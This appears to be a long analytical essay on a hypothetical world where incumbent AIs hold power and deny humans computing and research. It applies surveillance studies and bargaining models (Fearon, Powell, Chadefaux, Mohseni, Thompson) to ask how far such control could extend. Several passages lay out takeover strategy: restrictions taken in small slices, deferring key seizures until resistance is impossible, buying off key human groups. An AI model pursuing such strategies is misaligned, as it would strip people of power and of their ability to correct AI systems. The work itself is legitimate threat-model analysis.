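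Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in some places earlier than others. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures (large administrative areas) had completed it by 2005. Counties in these prefectures later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than counties elsewhere, depending on the statistical method.

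The second phase added street cameras, starting with 660 pilot counties and districts. The number of political prisoners in these places nearly doubled compared with the rest of the country, but from a low level, since the average county had only 0.13 a year.

Spending on welfare and agriculture, which was meant to win people over, grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so a shift of money to the police cannot fully explain it. This fits Xu's idea that local governments had less need to buy support.

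By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. The police might already have arrested most of the dissidents, or dissidents might have learned to hide. Xu could not tell from the data which explanation was right. The difference would matter greatly to incumbent AIs, because if dissidents had learned to hide, the remaining opponents would be the ones the cameras could not find.

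Xu counted arrests, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied protests directly in *AI-tocracy*, combining news reports of unrest across China with records of what local police bought. They first looked at whether unrest led the police to buy facial-recognition software. When unrest was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, purchases in the following quarter were higher by 0.20 standard deviations.

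Fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation using only changes in unrest that they could predict from the weather. The effect was larger, about 0.35 to 0.38. Purchases were barely higher just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to protests more than anticipating them. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

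It is harder to tell whether the software reduced later unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition software, the rise was a quarter smaller. Where they had bought cameras along with the software, it was only about half as large, but cameras alone made no difference.

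Software that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought from the same kinds of companies did not have this effect, so the explanation is probably not that well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests. A year after the police bought their software, they also hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Suppressing protest also improved the technology. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some were for governments and others for businesses.

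In a newer paper, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, partly because they watch themselves and one another. Their research suggests that this effect fades as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying. That would help people under incumbent AIs only if they had overestimated the risk. If the AIs caught nearly everyone who disobeyed, people would learn from experience to be more careful.

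### Control can grow while resistance falls

In China, unrest led to more surveillance, which then reduced unrest. This supports the fear that resistance brings deeper control, but not the fear that resistance and control keep increasing each other.

To see how the two processes differ, suppose the police buy one surveillance system after every protest. A town has ten protests in the first quarter, so the police buy ten systems. If each system reduces the number of protests by 5 per cent, there will be about six in the second quarter and four in each of the next two. After a year the police own 24 systems and face fewer than half as many protests as at the start.

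If each system instead angers people enough to increase protests by 5 per cent, the town will have 10, 16, 36 and then more than 200 protests in the four quarters. Everyone can see from this spiral that the policy has failed. When surveillance works, officials get no such warning, because the town becomes quieter each quarter and they have every reason to credit the systems and keep them.

In the first case, tightening slows down by itself because the police buy fewer systems when there are fewer protests. It would not slow down if the police also bought systems in anticipation of protests, or if the rules had to become stricter for some other reason, as limits on hardware would if training methods kept improving.

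Beraja and colleagues measured the amount of police technology by adding up past contracts, a total that can only rise, so they do not show that the police kept using everything they bought. Other evidence does suggest that repression lasts. PRIO's *The Death and Life of State Repression* describes research on periods of repression around the world between 1976 and 2006, which found that repression was "sticky", meaning that it changed slowly and seldom adapted to circumstances. Sanctions, foreign military intervention and public criticism did little to end it, but a move towards democracy often ended it. Governments that are slow to relax their control for this reason may also be slow to tighten it.

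### How much would apply to AIs?

The people in this scenario would still be human, so findings about how people respond to coercion should apply better than findings about how governments respond to dissent. People would still feel fear, anger and the wish for revenge if the enforcer were a machine. But Chechen and Vietnamese villagers lost homes and relatives, and most people under an AI ban would have no such grievance unless enforcement began to hurt them.

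It is also unclear whom people would be angry with. A villager can shoot at a patrol and a protester can shame a policeman, but if software denied someone access to a computer, there might be nobody nearby to attack or persuade. People might accept this more readily than a search by armed officers, or they might turn on any humans who worked for the AIs.

Evidence about governments is a poorer guide to how AIs would behave. Local police in China bought software after protests, but they had to consider their budgets and careers. Incumbent AIs might foresee a protest and act before it started, or conclude that it was harmless and ignore it. Xu's trade-off between welfare and arrests might not apply either. If the AIs kept people comfortable only to prevent trouble, better surveillance would leave them no reason to continue. But if they cared about people, or could provide for them using very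 few resources, they might have no reason to stop.

The AIs would also need a much higher success rate than any of these governments achieved, because a single hidden project could create a rival. Suppose people are running 20 such projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If surveillance stopped a quarter of the projects, the chance would still be 54 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, the AIs would have to stop at least 18 of the 20. Incumbent AIs might therefore seek more surveillance than would satisfy a dictator, even if open resistance had almost ended.

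## Why can each further restriction cost the AIs less than the last?

A restriction on computing power can make the next one easier to impose, even if nobody resists it, because it leaves people with less to fight with. But people who see where this leads might fight harder to keep what remains. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out which of these effects to expect when states bargain over territory, which is valuable in itself and also supplies soldiers and factories for the next war. Computing power is valuable in both ways too, since people can use it to run a hospital or to train a rival AI.

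### Why people would accept a small loss

Let *x* be the AIs' share of the world's computing and research capacity, so that humans hold 1 − *x*. In each period the AIs demand a new division, and humans either accept it or fight. The winner of a fight keeps all the capacity permanently. The AIs' chance of winning, *p*(*x*), depends on the share they held before the new demand, because they have not yet had time to use their latest gains. Each division that humans accept therefore determines what both sides can expect from a fight in the next round (the disagreement point).

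Suppose a fight does humans as much harm as one period's use of all the capacity is worth, so *c* = 1, and both sides value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so *d* = 0.9. Holding all the capacity forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The AIs start with a share of 0.6. In the simplest case, each side's chance of winning equals its share, so *p*(*x*) = *x*.

Humans would win a fight now with probability 0.4, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to them. If the AIs demand another 0.01 and humans accept, humans have 0.39 to use this period. They could still fight next period, with a slightly lower chance of winning, and that would be worth 0.39 × 10 − 1 = 2.9, or 2.61 discounted to today. Accepting is therefore worth 0.39 + 2.61 = 3, the same as fighting, so humans accept. If the AIs had demanded 0.02, accepting would have been worth only 2.9, and humans would have fought.

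Humans accept a restriction because doing so delays the losses from a fight. A loss of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one period later, so the delay reduces it by 0.1. Giving up 0.01 of the capacity for good means a loss of 0.01 × 10, which is also 0.1. The calculation is the same next period, so they accept again.

The humans in this example know that the AIs will demand more and that the losses will add up. They would like to threaten a fight over the next restriction, but the AIs have no reason to believe them, because that restriction will again be too small to fight over when it comes. Fearon compares this pattern to salami tactics, in which one side takes a large prize in slices, each too thin to be worth a fight.

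Humans do resist more when they know what their losses will lead to. If the two sides were dividing something with no military use, such as beaches, humans' chance of winning would stay at 0.4 whatever they gave up. The AIs could then take 0.1 at once but no more, leaving humans with 0.3 in every period, which is worth 3. With computing power, the AIs need ten periods to take the same 0.1, but they then continue to take more.

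### Does the slide speed up or stop?

When *p*(*x*) = *x*, each slice is *c*(1 − *d*)², or 1 × 0.1² = 0.01. By Fearon's formula, humans have nothing left after 40 periods. A higher cost of fighting makes the slices thicker, and more patience makes them thinner. If humans valued each period at 0.99 times the one before, each slice would be 0.0001, and humans would still have nothing left after 4,000 periods.

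A period is the time the AIs need to turn new capacity into strength, which might be weeks. Shorter periods would hardly change the overall speed. If the example's period is a year, AIs that took a slice every week instead, with the same yearly patience and the same losses from fighting, would take about 0.011 a year.

The outcome changes when a lead in capacity counts for more or less than its size. Fearon uses a straight line, *p*(*x*) = ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*, kept between 0 and 1, where the slope *b* measures how much an extra unit of capacity improves the chance of winning. The AIs' next share is then

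[½(1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) + *c*(1 − *d*)² + *bx*] / (1 − *d* + *db*).

A slope above 1 is offense dominance, in which a small change in resources greatly changes each side's chance of winning. With a slope of 1.5, a share of 0.6 gives the AIs a 65 per cent chance of winning. The formula puts their share in the next period at 0.885 / 1.45 = 0.6103, so the first slice they take is about 0.0103. Each later slice is 1.5 / 1.45 times the one before, or about 3.4 per cent larger. After 17 periods humans hold about 0.16. With less than a sixth of the capacity they have no chance of winning, so the AIs take the rest in the 18th period.

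Under defense dominance the slope is below 1. With a slope of 0.5, the AIs' first slice is about 0.0091, and each later one is about 9 per cent smaller than the last. The slices shrink towards zero, leaving humans with about 0.3. Humans would then have a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight, so fighting is worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as keeping 0.3 for ever. Any further demand would make them fight. If the AIs had started with 0.9, they would have had to hand some capacity back, because humans would have had a 30 per cent chance of winning and very little to lose.

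| Slope | AIs' chance of winning at the start | Humans' share after 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defense dominance) | 55% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.5 (offense dominance) | 65% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Each restriction makes the next one easier to impose only under offense dominance, where the AIs gain a little more from the same threat each time. With a slope of 1, each restriction is as hard to impose as the last, though humans still lose everything. Under defense dominance, each restriction is harder to impose than the last. The early losses look much alike in all three cases, so people who had given up about 0.05 over five years could not tell from that whether the losses would ever stop.

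Humans could lose everything sooner than Fearon's formula implies. Once their chance of winning a fight falls below 10 per cent, fighting would do them more harm than they could expect to gain from it, so they would have no reason to refuse even a demand for everything.

Much also depends on the AIs making the take-it-or-leave-it demands. With a slope of 1, whichever side makes the demands gradually eliminates the other, so humans would win if they could make them. With a slope of 1.5, and a fight that also reduces the AIs' payoff by 1, both sides would rather accept any division that gives the AIs between 0.3 and 0.7 than fight. A different way of bargaining might therefore have kept the AIs' share at 0.6. The AIs pass 0.7 in the ninth period, and from then on they would rather fight than keep the division where it is. Fearon proved that any peaceful series of deals that moves steadily in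 one direction must then keep favouring the AIs, however the two sides bargain. This is one reason commitments that bind the AIs might have to come early.

### When people would fight instead

In this model, nobody fights as long as *p*(*x*) is smooth, meaning that a small change in capacity changes each side's chance of winning only slightly. A fight becomes possible when a single step shifts power abruptly. Fearon's examples are rivers and mountain ranges, which give an army a large advantage as soon as it crosses them.

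Suppose the AIs hold half the capacity but use it better, so that they would win a fight with probability 0.65. Next they want the last advanced chip factory outside their control, which would raise that probability to 0.95. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, so humans can expect 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 from fighting now. If they give up the factory, they keep at most 0.5 this period, and by the next period they would lose more by fighting than they could expect to gain, so the AIs could take everything. Humans therefore fight rather than give up the factory.

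Both sides would have done better with a permanent split of 0.6 to 0.4. That split is worth 6 to the AIs, compared with 5.5 from a fight, and 4 to humans. But once the AIs had the factory, nothing would stop them from taking more than 0.6.

The AIs press their demand here because a fight is worth 5.5 to them and living with half the capacity forever is worth 5. If they had preferred keeping what they held to fighting, people's willingness to fight would have kept the factory safe. That willingness also protects capacity that can be taken only in large pieces. In the first example, with a slope of 1, suppose the smallest piece the AIs could take was 0.05. Humans would get 2.6 from accepting the loss and 3 from fighting, so they would refuse. The AIs would get 6 from leaving things as they are and, if a fight also reduced their payoff by 1, 5 from fighting, so they would leave the remaining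 capacity alone.

Powell gives a general condition for when peace must fail. Call what each side could get by fighting now *M*ₐ for the AIs and *M*ₕ for humans, what the AIs could get by fighting next period *M*′ₐ, and the value of everything there is to divide *V*. Bargaining breaks down if

*dM*′ₐ − *M*ₐ > *V* − (*M*ₐ + *M*ₕ).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two sides would together lose by fighting. In the factory example, a fight is worth 5.5 to the AIs now and would be worth 8.5 next period, or 7.65 in today's terms. The shift is therefore 2.15, which exceeds the combined loss of 2. Even if the AIs offered humans the use of all the world's capacity for one period in return for the factory, they could not credibly promise enough afterwards. Humans would get 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 in total, less than the 2.5 they would get by fighting now. By contrast,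 a slice of 0.01 improves what the AIs could get from a fight by only 0.1.

Smaller jumps than this can also start a fight, depending on who wants the division to change. If the AIs want more, almost any jump is enough when both sides are very patient. It takes a larger jump if humans are dissatisfied and the AIs would have to return capacity to keep the peace. Powell calculates that, if a fight destroys a fraction *D* of everything, patient AIs would refuse and fight only if returning the capacity reduced their chance of winning by more than *D*/(1 − *D*). If a fight destroyed a fifth of everything, the drop would have to exceed 25 percentage points. AIs could therefore return a good deal of ordinary computing power rather than fight, though perhaps not a factory like the one in the example.

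People might also overestimate how much one more concession would weaken them. Fearon mentions a suggestion by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that leaders may not distinguish between small differences in probability. They may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more. People who thought this way about their last large data centre might fight for it even if losing it made little difference.

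An experiment with students suggests that people follow this logic only loosely. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011), one player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or force a costly lottery for all of it. After the first round, the proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30 to 70 per cent. In one version, each pair had a 70 per cent chance of playing another round, so the coming shift mattered a great deal, and the theory predicted that responders would reject every first offer. In the other, the chance of another round was 30 per cent, and the theory predicted that responders would accept a suitable offer.

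Once the players had some practice, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the version with the longer future and 51 per cent in the version with the shorter one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is modest. With the longer future, players accepted more than a third of the offers they should have rejected according to the theory. With the shorter one, they rejected about half the offers, though the theory predicted they would accept them. This was partly because proposers offered 0.63 on average instead of the theoretical 0.73. The students were playing for a few dollars, and people whose freedom was at stake might behave differently. Still, AIs that took exactly as much as the calculation allowed would probably provoke some fights they did not expect. They would be safer imposing smaller restrictions each time, and their control would then deepen more slowly.

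### Could the two sides bargain over the shift itself?

Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009), in *The slippery slope of concession*, view a series of small concessions favorably. They show that the side likely to lose a conflict can always avoid it by making such concessions, provided that both sides know the same facts and are equally patient. People facing incumbent AIs would benefit greatly from avoiding a war, but the concessions that prevented it would also leave them with nothing, at least when the slope is 1 or more.

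In *Bargaining over power* (2011), the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux objects that power does not have to shift. He writes that most theories of war let states bargain over land or money but treat their future strength as fixed. In practice, a rising state can give up some of the strength that frightens its neighbours. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but at the Washington naval conference of 1922 it agreed to limits under which it scrapped ships it had already begun to build. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel under a joint authority, so that neither could rearm without the other noticing. Chadefaux proved that in a simple model where two sides can trade military capabilities separately from everything else, they never fight, however fast power would otherwise shift.

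Incumbent AIs could make the same kind of offer. If they wanted the chip factory for its output, they could dismantle enough of their weapons to leave their chance of winning at 0.65.

Chadefaux also explains that such offers fail when a capability, such as knowledge or experience, can't be handed over. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because intangible strengths mostly work together with material ones, so a state that can't give up its knowledge can give up tanks instead. AIs that had learned a better way to fight could likewise offset that advantage by running on fewer chips, but people would need to be able to count the chips.

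Offers also fail when the thing in dispute is both useful in itself and a source of power, as computing is, and the declining side cares about the future but the rising side does not. The rising side then won't make sacrifices now for the sake of peace later. AIs that expected to last for centuries would be a patient rising side, which lowers the risk of war but does not protect people's share.

A third obstacle would arise if several AIs held power together. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. Similarly, one AI might be willing to give up weapons to satisfy humans but keep them for fear of the other AIs. A new leader may also drop the old one's promises, and an AI's successor, or a retrained version of the same AI, could do the same.

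Even without these obstacles, the AIs would have a reason to bargain over the shift only if humans would otherwise fight. Humans would fight over the factory, but they accept a slice of 0.01 without compensation. Chadefaux's solution would therefore help people with sudden losses of power but do little about gradual ones.

### Which case fits computing and research?

Nobody has measured how a share of the world's computing would affect a fight between humans and AIs. The closest evidence comes from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A model with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Since it also had two thirds of the computing in the match, this result matches the case *p*(*x*) = *x*.

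Jones noticed that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. Perhaps skill at Hex comes down to having a larger pool of strategies to pick from. The slope that Jones fitted to the data is slightly steeper than this contest implies. A player with ten times as much computing as its opponent had an advantage of 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means winning about 95 per cent of games. It would win 91 per cent if its chance of winning equalled its share of the computing. The difference would put Hex slightly on the side of offense dominance.

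Playing strength in Hex also rose smoothly with computing. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similarly regular relationship in Connect Four and Pentago. If conflict worked like this, humans who lost computing power gradually would never have a good moment to fight. But players in a board game start with equal positions and fixed rules, whereas incumbent AIs would start with armed machines and sensors. Humans with half the computing would therefore have much less than an even chance of winning.

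Whether a lead in computing lasts may depend on what the computing is used for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who spend exponentially more on computing with developers whose budget stays fixed, while chips and training methods keep improving for both. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, the poorer developers eventually catch up because the leaders' scores can't rise past the ceiling. The leaders stay ahead permanently on most measures without one, such as the length of task an AI can complete.

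If humans needed an AI only for a fixed purpose, such as securing their own computers against a known kind of attack, a small share of the world's capacity might be enough. Losing part of a large share would then hardly affect their prospects, which is close to defense dominance. But a rival AI would have to outwit incumbents that kept improving, and with only a small share of capacity, humans would fall further and further behind.

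The hopeful case also depends on people getting better chips and methods every year, and a research ban would stop these improvements. People whose effective computing power had stopped growing could stay behind even on a measure with a ceiling, unless they were already close to it. A research ban might therefore do more than confiscating chips to change who would win, and people would have more reason to fight over it.

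Research is also harder than hardware to restrict in small steps, because a single training method can make a large difference to what every chip can do. Losing ASML's chipmaking machines would be just as abrupt as losing such a method. AIs that understood the model would begin with hardware that nobody would miss much, and leave training methods and ASML's machines until people were too weak to fight for them.

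The slide is most likely to stop if people's strength comes from something other than computers. Someone who can cut a power line can do it just as well after losing a data centre. If most of what humans could do to the AIs were like this, the humans' chance of winning would barely change as their share fell, and the slope would be close to zero.

### Where the model could mislead

The states in Fearon's model always want more land, but incumbent AIs might want only to prevent a rival AI. They would then have no reason to keep taking computing capacity once humans had too little to build one. People might then keep their home computers, even if they could never have defended them. But better training methods would keep reducing how much capacity the AIs could safely leave them.

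The total to be divided is also fixed in the model, but the world's computing capacity is growing. Suppose the AIs hold 0.6 and double their own capacity in a year while humans' stays the same. The AIs' share rises to 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 without their taking anything from humans. With a slope of 1, that equals 15 slices in a single period, far more than humans would accept without compensation. A deal is still possible by Powell's condition, since the shift is worth about 0.85 and peace saves 2, but the AIs would have to offer something in return, and they might not think of building their own data centres as a demand.

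Fearon treats each side as a single player, but humans are far from unified. Suppose 100 groups hold equal parts of the humans' 0.4, or 0.004 each. If the AIs confiscated everything one group had, the loss to humanity as a whole would be well under 0.01. The other groups would not think that loss worth fighting over, and the targeted group could not win a fight alone.

Divisions among people can also cause fights that hurt most of them. Powell describes leaders who expect to lose office if they settle. Suppose humans can keep 0.4 of everything by settling, or fight a war that destroys a fifth of everything and that they have a 40 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to humans as a whole, so they should settle. But suppose also that whoever governs gets 80 per cent of what humans hold and the opposition gets the rest. The current leaders have a 30 per cent chance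 of staying in office if they settle and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. Settling is then worth about 0.15 to them and fighting about 0.24, so they fight. The AIs could make settling the better choice for these leaders by ensuring that those who gave way stayed in office.

Both sides in the model also know exactly how likely each is to win a war and how much the war would harm each of them. In reality the AIs would have to guess how much a war would harm humans. If they put that harm at 1 and it was really 0.5, the most they could safely take each period would be 0.005, and a demand for 0.01 would start a war. Better information does not always prevent war, though. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, it learned that it could not accept his demands.

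Finally, the model assumes that humans have some chance of winning. With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, AIs that were at least 90 per cent sure of victory could demand everything in the first period, and humans considering only their odds of winning would give it to them. Real populations sometimes fight anyway. Fearon lists several small states that fought great powers with almost no chance of winning, including Denmark against Prussia and Chechnya against Russia. He suggests that they may have hoped for outside help or wanted a reputation for resisting, or that their leaders had more to lose from surrender than their citizens did.

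## What bargaining power would people still have?

People who could never win a fight against the AIs may still have leverage if they can withhold something or do damage when bargaining fails. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AIs will keep needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model. In the model, the relationship does not stay good for both once AIs can do without people and have little to fear from them, unless the AIs value people's welfare for its own sake.

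### What people can withhold or damage

In the model, humans and AIs divide one unit of resources. AIs that care nothing for people will give up a share only if they would do worse without a deal. How much worse depends on the AIs' independence, θ, and the cost of conflict, γ. Independence is the fraction of their full output that the AIs could produce without human help. The cost of conflict is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same full output.

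Without a deal, the AIs keep all the resources but produce only θ − γ of their full output. With a deal, they have human help but lose output in proportion to the share they hand over. The most they will give up is therefore 1 − θ + γ. If *x*ₕ is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI, bargaining can get them there only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before. If the AIs' independence is 0.7 and people could destroy another 0.1 of the AIs' output, the AIs would give up any share below 0.4, so a deal is possible. If independence rises to 0.85 and the damage people can do falls to 0.02, the limit drops to 0.17, and the AIs would reject any deal that gave people the 0.2 they need.

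Mohseni does not discuss capability denial, so using the model to explain such a change extends it. Denial would probably affect γ most, because building a rival AI may be the worst thing people could do to the incumbents. Independence would rise mainly through automation, which the incumbents could pursue with or without a denial. In the example, the limit falls below 0.2 only if both changes happen. Denial alone would lower it from 0.4 to 0.32, and automation alone would lower it to 0.25.

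The AIs' capability does not otherwise affect the limit, because what they gain from human help grows in proportion to what they produce without it. But as their output grows, the threat of sabotage weakens. Damage worth 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but only a hundredth of an output of 1,000.

The share people need can shrink too. In Mohseni's formula for human well-being, a needed share of 0.2 means that AI has made the resources people hold five times as productive. If those resources became ten times as productive, people would need a share of only 0.1, and a limit of 0.17 would be enough again. A ban on research would slow this improvement unless the AIs shared their own inventions.

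Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose the limit is 0.4, but the AIs can make a single final offer, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half the well-being they had before AI. The AIs then need to offer only enough to match that half. By Mohseni's formula, that is a share of about 0.08, provided that so small a share can keep human workers and institutions going. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model, leaving out the damage people could do. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with AIs that did not care about people produced one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

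The incumbents might also have spared people out of slight regard for them. In Mohseni's model, slight regard is not enough if the AIs have a use for every resource they can get. Suppose the AIs need nothing from people, and people again need a share of 0.2. If the AIs could produce 1 unit of what they want from all the world's resources, they would leave people that share only if they gave human welfare a weight of at least 0.24, out of a maximum of 1. If they could produce 100 units, the weight would have to be at least 0.97. The exact figures depend on how one measures each side's welfare, but the required weight rises towards 1 as the AIs become more capable.

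If AIs wanted nothing that people had, they could leave people alone, and people would keep their old standard of living even without any leverage. Mohseni accepts this but points out that AIs could make people poorer without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. People may also value being able to correct the AIs, which a comfortable income would not replace. Capability denial would remove one of their main ways of making those corrections.

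### Who would have the leverage

The AIs could depend heavily on human work without any particular group of humans gaining from it. Suppose ten towns can each do the maintenance that the AIs need. If one town asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can offer to do the work for less. The towns undercut one another until the one chosen is no better off than it would be without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens no matter how much the AIs need the work. The towns could avoid it by bargaining together, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

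The people with bargaining power would be those who control something the AIs cannot get elsewhere. ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, have no substitute, so whoever ran them could demand a great deal from AIs that wanted more chips. But the AIs in power would have reason to take control of the machines, both to get chips without bargaining and to keep a rival AI from getting them.

In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AIs need. That group stays as well off as before AI until the AIs' independence reaches 0.92, even if the AIs care nothing for humans. At 0.5, everyone else already depends on the AIs caring a great deal about them. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If such a gap existed, incumbents could keep a few essential people content while denying computing power to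 the rest.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AIs could do without people, which would mean producing their own power, chips and robots even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent even within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

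Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, often in scattered places such as a mine in Chile. People's leverage would depend on what kind of work is left. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Almost anyone could replace such a worker, so even millions of them would have little leverage unless they organised. Lee's technicians in Taiwanese chip factories would have much more, because they know things about their machines that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AIs could learn these skills in training or work them out by trial and error.

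Skilled workers could also help make themselves unnecessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AIs that design robots and manage the human workers who build them. Those workers would have the most leverage before the robots were finished. But a worker who refused to help would lose the wages and barely delay the robots, because someone else would take the job.

People may not know exactly when this leverage disappears. In a January 2026 post, Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the work and it is unclear how replaceable the few humans still involved are. People might then hold out for terms that the AIs no longer have any reason to grant.

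### Could AIs gain more from trade than from theft?

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and wants the zinc that humans own. The AI is stronger than the humans and gives their welfare no weight. Thompson asks what could still stop it from stealing everything.

People could threaten to punish the AI for theft. If punishing the theft would leave them better off than letting it pass, the AI will believe the threat and buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson's examples of punishment include fines, cutting off the AI's internet access and limiting its electricity and computing power. Under a denial, the incumbents would limit people's computing power, so few of these threats would be credible.

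People who cannot punish an AI might still be able to leave it. In Thompson's next case, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Suppose an AI that steals everything gains 10 this year but only 2 in each later year, because people have left. If it takes a moderate amount, they stay and it gains 6 every year. An AI then gains more from moderation if it values each year more than half as much as the year before.

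European history shows that workers' bargaining power depends partly on whether they have somewhere else to go. After the Black Death, serfdom became harsher in eastern Europe, while landlords in western Europe came to rely less on force, although a similar share of people had died. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers an explanation. Scarce labour is worth more, which gives landlords more reason to force people to work, but coercion falls where workers have better alternatives. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) applies this second effect to towns that offered work outside the landlords' control. AIs that needed human labour might therefore use more force if people had nowhere else to go, so being needed would not be enough to protect people.

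Thompson recognises that leaving is no help if the AIs collude or if one is much stronger than the others. Incumbent AIs could also compete for human workers while agreeing to let nobody build a rival AI. Planters in the American South after the Civil War competed for workers, but laws against hiring away another planter's workers helped them keep wages down. Under a similar arrangement, people could move to an AI that taxed them less but not to one that allowed forbidden research.

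The incumbent AIs might keep such an agreement fairly easily, because a human-built rival could threaten all of them, including the one that sheltered its makers. An incumbent that was falling behind might take the risk anyway. Where the AIs do compete for human help, Mohseni finds that competition can raise people's share only to 1 − θ. If independence (θ) is 0.85, people get at most 0.15, however many AIs are bidding.

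People who cannot leave may still benefit from a patient ruler. If an AI expects to rule them for a long time, it gains more by taxing them moderately than by taking so much that they stop producing. Thompson adds that the AI might commit to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more. He expects AIs to be patient because they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan.

However, patience could make such a ruler stricter about research. Suppose people pay an AI 6 units of tax a year under a research ban. Without the ban they would be more productive and pay 9, but each year there would be a 5 per cent chance that a rival AI took everything from the ruler. If the ruler valued each year at half the one before, the ban would be worth 12 to it and open research about 17, so it would allow research. If it valued each year at 0.99 times the one before, the ban would be worth 600 and open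 research about 151, so it would ban research. A more patient ruler places more value on future taxes, so it has more to lose if a rival replaces it.

Human rulers have made similar choices. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and industry in the nineteenth century because they feared losing power, although industry would have given them more to tax. In their model, rulers allow new technology if they feel secure or if strong competition forces them to keep up. Rulers in between block it because they are fairly secure but could lose their position through change. Incumbent AIs that feared a human-built rival would be in that middle position.

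In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything, so it gains nothing by keeping people productive. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapted this case from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Threatening to withhold something works only if the incumbent AIs want people to produce it. They want people to stop doing research that could lead to a rival, so withholding that research would be obedience. People could withhold zinc or repair work instead, but this would give them leverage only if they all held out together and the AIs couldn't do the work themselves.

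Thompson thinks human work will keep some value because an AI's computing power will have better uses than routine tasks. The economics writer Noah Smith has made a similar argument, but Mohseni notes that Smith himself allows an exception if AIs can turn energy into more computing power, because they could then benefit from starving people and using the energy themselves. Human work must also be worth more to the AIs than the resources people need to live. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

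A research ban might barely reduce the value of human work, because AIs that were much better at research would not have paid people to do it anyway. People could still have physical skills, practical knowledge and goods to sell. Thompson suggests that if the AIs needed none of these, people could pay them to limit harms such as pollution. But if the AIs wanted nothing that people could offer, it is unclear what people could pay with.

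In Thompson's model, an AI takes everything only if people cannot punish it, cannot leave and cannot count on its patience. But limiting people's computing and research takes much less from them than that. An AI could pay its zinc suppliers a fair price for centuries and still forbid them to build a rival AI.

### Losing leverage without resisting

People could lose most of their leverage even if they obeyed every rule and order and no AI sought power or feared a rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this might happen as companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind.

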